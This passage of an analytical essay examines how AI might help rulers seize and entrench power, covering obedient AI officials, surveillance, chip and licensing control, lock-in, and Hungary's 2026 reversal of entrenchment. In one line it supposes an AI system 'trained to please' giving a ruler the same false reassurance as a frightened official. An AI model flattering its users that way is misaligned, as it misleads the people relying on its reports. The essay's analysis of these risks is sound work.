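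**Obedient AI.** Orbán still depended on people to run the state. Forethought warns that if AI does their work, strikes and civil disobedience may have little effect, and a ruler could replace the allies who helped with the coup. A ruler who purges a general normally has to appoint another, who might also plot. Replacing generals with obedient AI would remove that problem. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president puts loyal AI throughout the executive branch while officials resign in protest, and the courts allow it.

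Replacing soldiers and police would take longer because it requires robots. Forethought cites an estimate that humanoid robots cost about $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 an hour once factories mass-produce them. They would also have to become far more capable. Until then, the ruler would need human soldiers, and by Sudduth's figures the protection a successful coup gives lasts only about three years. Once robots replaced the soldiers, the ruler would depend on whoever updates and repairs the machines, unless AI did that work too.

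AI surveillance could help rulers avoid the mistakes that often bring them down. *Democracy by Mistake* (2020) examines every transition to democracy since 1800 and finds evidence that more than two-thirds came about through errors by rulers who were trying to prevent democracy. Some rulers, for example, call a referendum because they overestimate their support. An AI system that read people's messages might warn the ruler not to hold the vote, though one trained to please might give the same false reassurance as a frightened official. Opponents with equally good AI could hide their messages better, but they could still be tracked through cameras and their phones.

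**Computing power.** Buying up chips gives a company only a temporary advantage if others can keep buying new ones. Suppose it owns 60% of the world's AI chips and then stops buying while the world's stock doubles every year. Its share falls to 30% after one year and 15% after two. To keep its position, it would have to keep outspending everyone else or control the chip factories. A government can ration computing power more cheaply, because large data centres are hard to hide and need a lot of electricity. It has no authority over data centres abroad, but it can punish citizens who use them.

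A licensing rule can keep rivals out even after they catch up, depending on what it requires. If companies must pass a safety test, a follower can enter the market once its model is good enough. If the law fixes the number of licences or lets existing holders vote on new ones, a follower with an equal model still can't enter. This is why the three council seats that the fictional Apex AI obtains in Hadshar's story are useful to it. A government can also exclude a company that is ahead, as the US did for a time with its order against Anthropic's Fable 5.

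A ban on open models would do little at first, because a government can't recall models that people have already downloaded. Over time, it would leave people with outdated models. A ban in the United States wouldn't stop Chinese companies, which make the best open-weight models, from releasing more. But it could stop American companies from hosting them, and most people don't have the hardware to run the largest models themselves.

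### How long AI could make a regime last

Dictatorships usually end because rulers die, successors want different things or officials stop obeying. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do any intellectual work that people can do, might remove these causes. An institution could store a detailed record of its founders' goals and have AI systems carry them out. Unlike human successors, later AI systems could be exact copies of the first ones. They could check one another for errors, and backups kept in different places would survive a disaster. The paper concludes that such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years or longer.

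They argue only that this would be possible, and don't show that anyone is likely to do it. They assume that people can build AI that reliably pursues the goals they give it. The institution would also have to be strong enough to defeat any outside threat. A dictator who has defeated domestic opponents but still faces foreign states with equally good AI has met only part of that requirement. Forethought thinks a coup in the leading AI country could meet the rest if very fast AI progress gave that country dominance over all others.

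Supporters of the lock-in idea have also acknowledged how uncertain it is. Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* names lock-in as one of the weakest points in the blog's series arguing that this could be the most important century in history. It calls the series' discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and says no in-depth technical report supports it. *AGI and Lock-in* later provided a fuller argument, but nobody can test a claim about millions of years. To judge a short lead, it is enough to ask whether a regime could last a few decades longer with AI than without it. Replacing soldiers and officials with AI would plausibly have that effect.

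### Whether new rulers are too fragile

More than half of the leaders who took office irregularly between 1945 and 2015 also left irregularly, according to data cited by Zhu. A new ruler who relies on AI might be even easier to remove if the systems failed or a technician changed sides.

According to Sudduth's evidence, a coup leader faces the least danger at the start and more later, which gives the new ruler time to act. Opponents who move too early can strengthen the ruler. Timoneda and colleagues, using data from 114 countries between 1946 and 2010, find that dictators rapidly concentrate power after surviving a coup attempt, because the attempt gives them a reason and an opportunity to do so.

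Nearly all this evidence comes from countries that were already dictatorships. A coup leader in an old democracy would face courts, local governments and a public that might never accept the new regime, so Luttwak doubts that anyone could hold Britain for long. Such resistance is a good reason to expect most of these attempts to fail while rulers still need human cooperation, but a weaker one if the army is already automated.

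### Whether foreign states could help the opposition

Foreign governments with equally good AI could give a ruler's opponents models, money and remote access to data centres. This help would undo much of the effect of rationing and bans on open models, and could also help the opposition expose false claims about how many people support the regime.

Outside help has limits, though. V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, reports in a January 2025 policy brief that foreign support and pressure have helped restore democracy in many countries, but only where strong democratic groups were already active. If the ruler has jailed the members of those groups, there may be nobody left to help. Foreign governments may also prefer the ruler. The American vice president, JD Vance, campaigned for Orbán in the last days of Hungary's 2026 election, according to Axios' *Earthquake in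 Hungary* (2026).

### Whether a later government could repeal the rules

Despite Vance's help, Orbán lost the Hungarian election on 12 April 2026 after 16 years in power, and he conceded. PISM's *TISZA wins constitutional majority in Hungarian parliamentary elections* (2026) reports that the opposition party, Tisza, was set to have 138 of the 199 seats. It needed 133 seats to amend the constitution and the roughly 60 special laws that govern important state institutions.

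The new government quickly dismissed many of Orbán's appointees, suspended the news service of public radio and television, and closed an office that critics said Orbán had used to intimidate them. On 13 July parliament passed an amendment to remove the president, Tamás Sulyok, by 139 votes to six, according to ABC News' *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president* (2026). Sulyok could have delayed new laws by sending them to the Constitutional Court. The Irish Times' *Hungary's president steps down after new government passes constitutional amendment* (2026) reports that he stepped down on 19 July, 14 weeks after the election.

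Hungary is the best recent evidence that voters can undo even thorough constitutional entrenchment, but it also suggests that they may need a supermajority in parliament to do it. Tisza won 53% of the vote, which the electoral system turned into 69% of the seats. With six fewer seats, it could have formed a government but couldn't have changed the constitution, and Orbán's appointees would have been much harder to remove. The entrenchment had also lasted 16 years by then, far longer than any lead an AI company has had.

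V-Dem counts 99 periods between 1900 and 2023 in which a democracy became substantially less democratic. Democracy broke down in about 80% of them. In 46% of the 99, it broke down and then recovered, on average within five years of the start of the decline. According to the brief, recovery becomes "close to impossible" after ten years, with Bolivia as a possible exception. Hungary may be a clearer exception, though a change of government doesn't by itself restore the old level of democracy.

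Recoveries often don't last either. *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) finds that nearly 90% of the countries that returned to democracy since 1994 failed to stay at their regained level for five years. In Poland, the previous government had filled the Constitutional Tribunal with its supporters, and the tribunal obstructed the next government's media reforms. A president allied with the old government also used his veto power. Removing such people by the proper procedures is slow, but breaking the rules to remove them faster weakens respect for the law. Fidesz now accuses Hungary's new government of doing this.

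New leaders sometimes keep the powers they inherit, as Bianchi and colleagues say happened in Zambia after the 2021 election, so the figure of 90% doesn't mean that the old rulers came back. A law that gives a president control of the country's AI chips could likewise outlast that president, because the next one may want that control too.

Repeal also requires someone with the power to repeal. Orbán accepted defeat in an election he could not fully control. A ruler with an automated army might cancel the election or ignore the result without depending on officers to obey.

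### Whether limiting AI for safety creates the same problem

Governments and companies might restrict computing power, license developers or ban open models for good reasons, such as keeping biological weapons out of terrorists' hands. But the restrictions would favour whoever escapes them, even if nobody intended that. Licensed companies would have the best models and the expertise to advise on who else should get a licence.

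Konwinski calls the result a "permissioned frontier", where researchers can work on the most advanced AI only if a few companies let them. His example is a policy that allowed Anthropic to secretly make its model's answers worse for users who seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic dropped the policy after criticism, but Konwinski objects that the company thought the decision was its to make. He proposes a research commons, funded by governments and charities, that would give independent scientists frontier-scale computing power. He accepts that it couldn't match the largest companies' budgets. But the public might still gain experts who could recognise a dangerous capability inside a company, which would shorten insiders' lead over everyone else.

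Unlimited diffusion carries serious risks of its own. If a model can help a small group make a pandemic virus, releasing its weights gives that ability to every group with the hardware to run it. Defences may take years to build, and some attacks may have no good defence. Deterrence works poorly when the attackers are numerous, anonymous or willing to die. With more developers, there are also more places where a thief could steal a dangerous model. People who oppose unlimited diffusion for these reasons accept some concentration of AI and try to put it under wider political control, for example by letting a legislature decide what the most powerful systems may do.

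A government can repeal a restriction only if the people who benefit from it haven't used it to take control of the government. Supporters of restriction rely on this condition when they argue that a restriction, unlike the release of a model, can be undone. A temporary limit on one dangerous capability is less likely to enable such a takeover than a permanent limit on who may build advanced AI. For example, biologists could wait for a model's help with virus research until there were defences against engineered viruses, while opposition parties, courts and journalists got the newest models for everything else.

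Forethought advises governments not to put AI development into a single project unless they must do so to reduce other risks. That depends on how dangerous the next models are, and the companies and officials who would run the project are likely to know the most about this. An independent body with its own access to the models could check their claims before a legislature approved the project, and the legislature could make any restrictions expire unless it voted to renew them.
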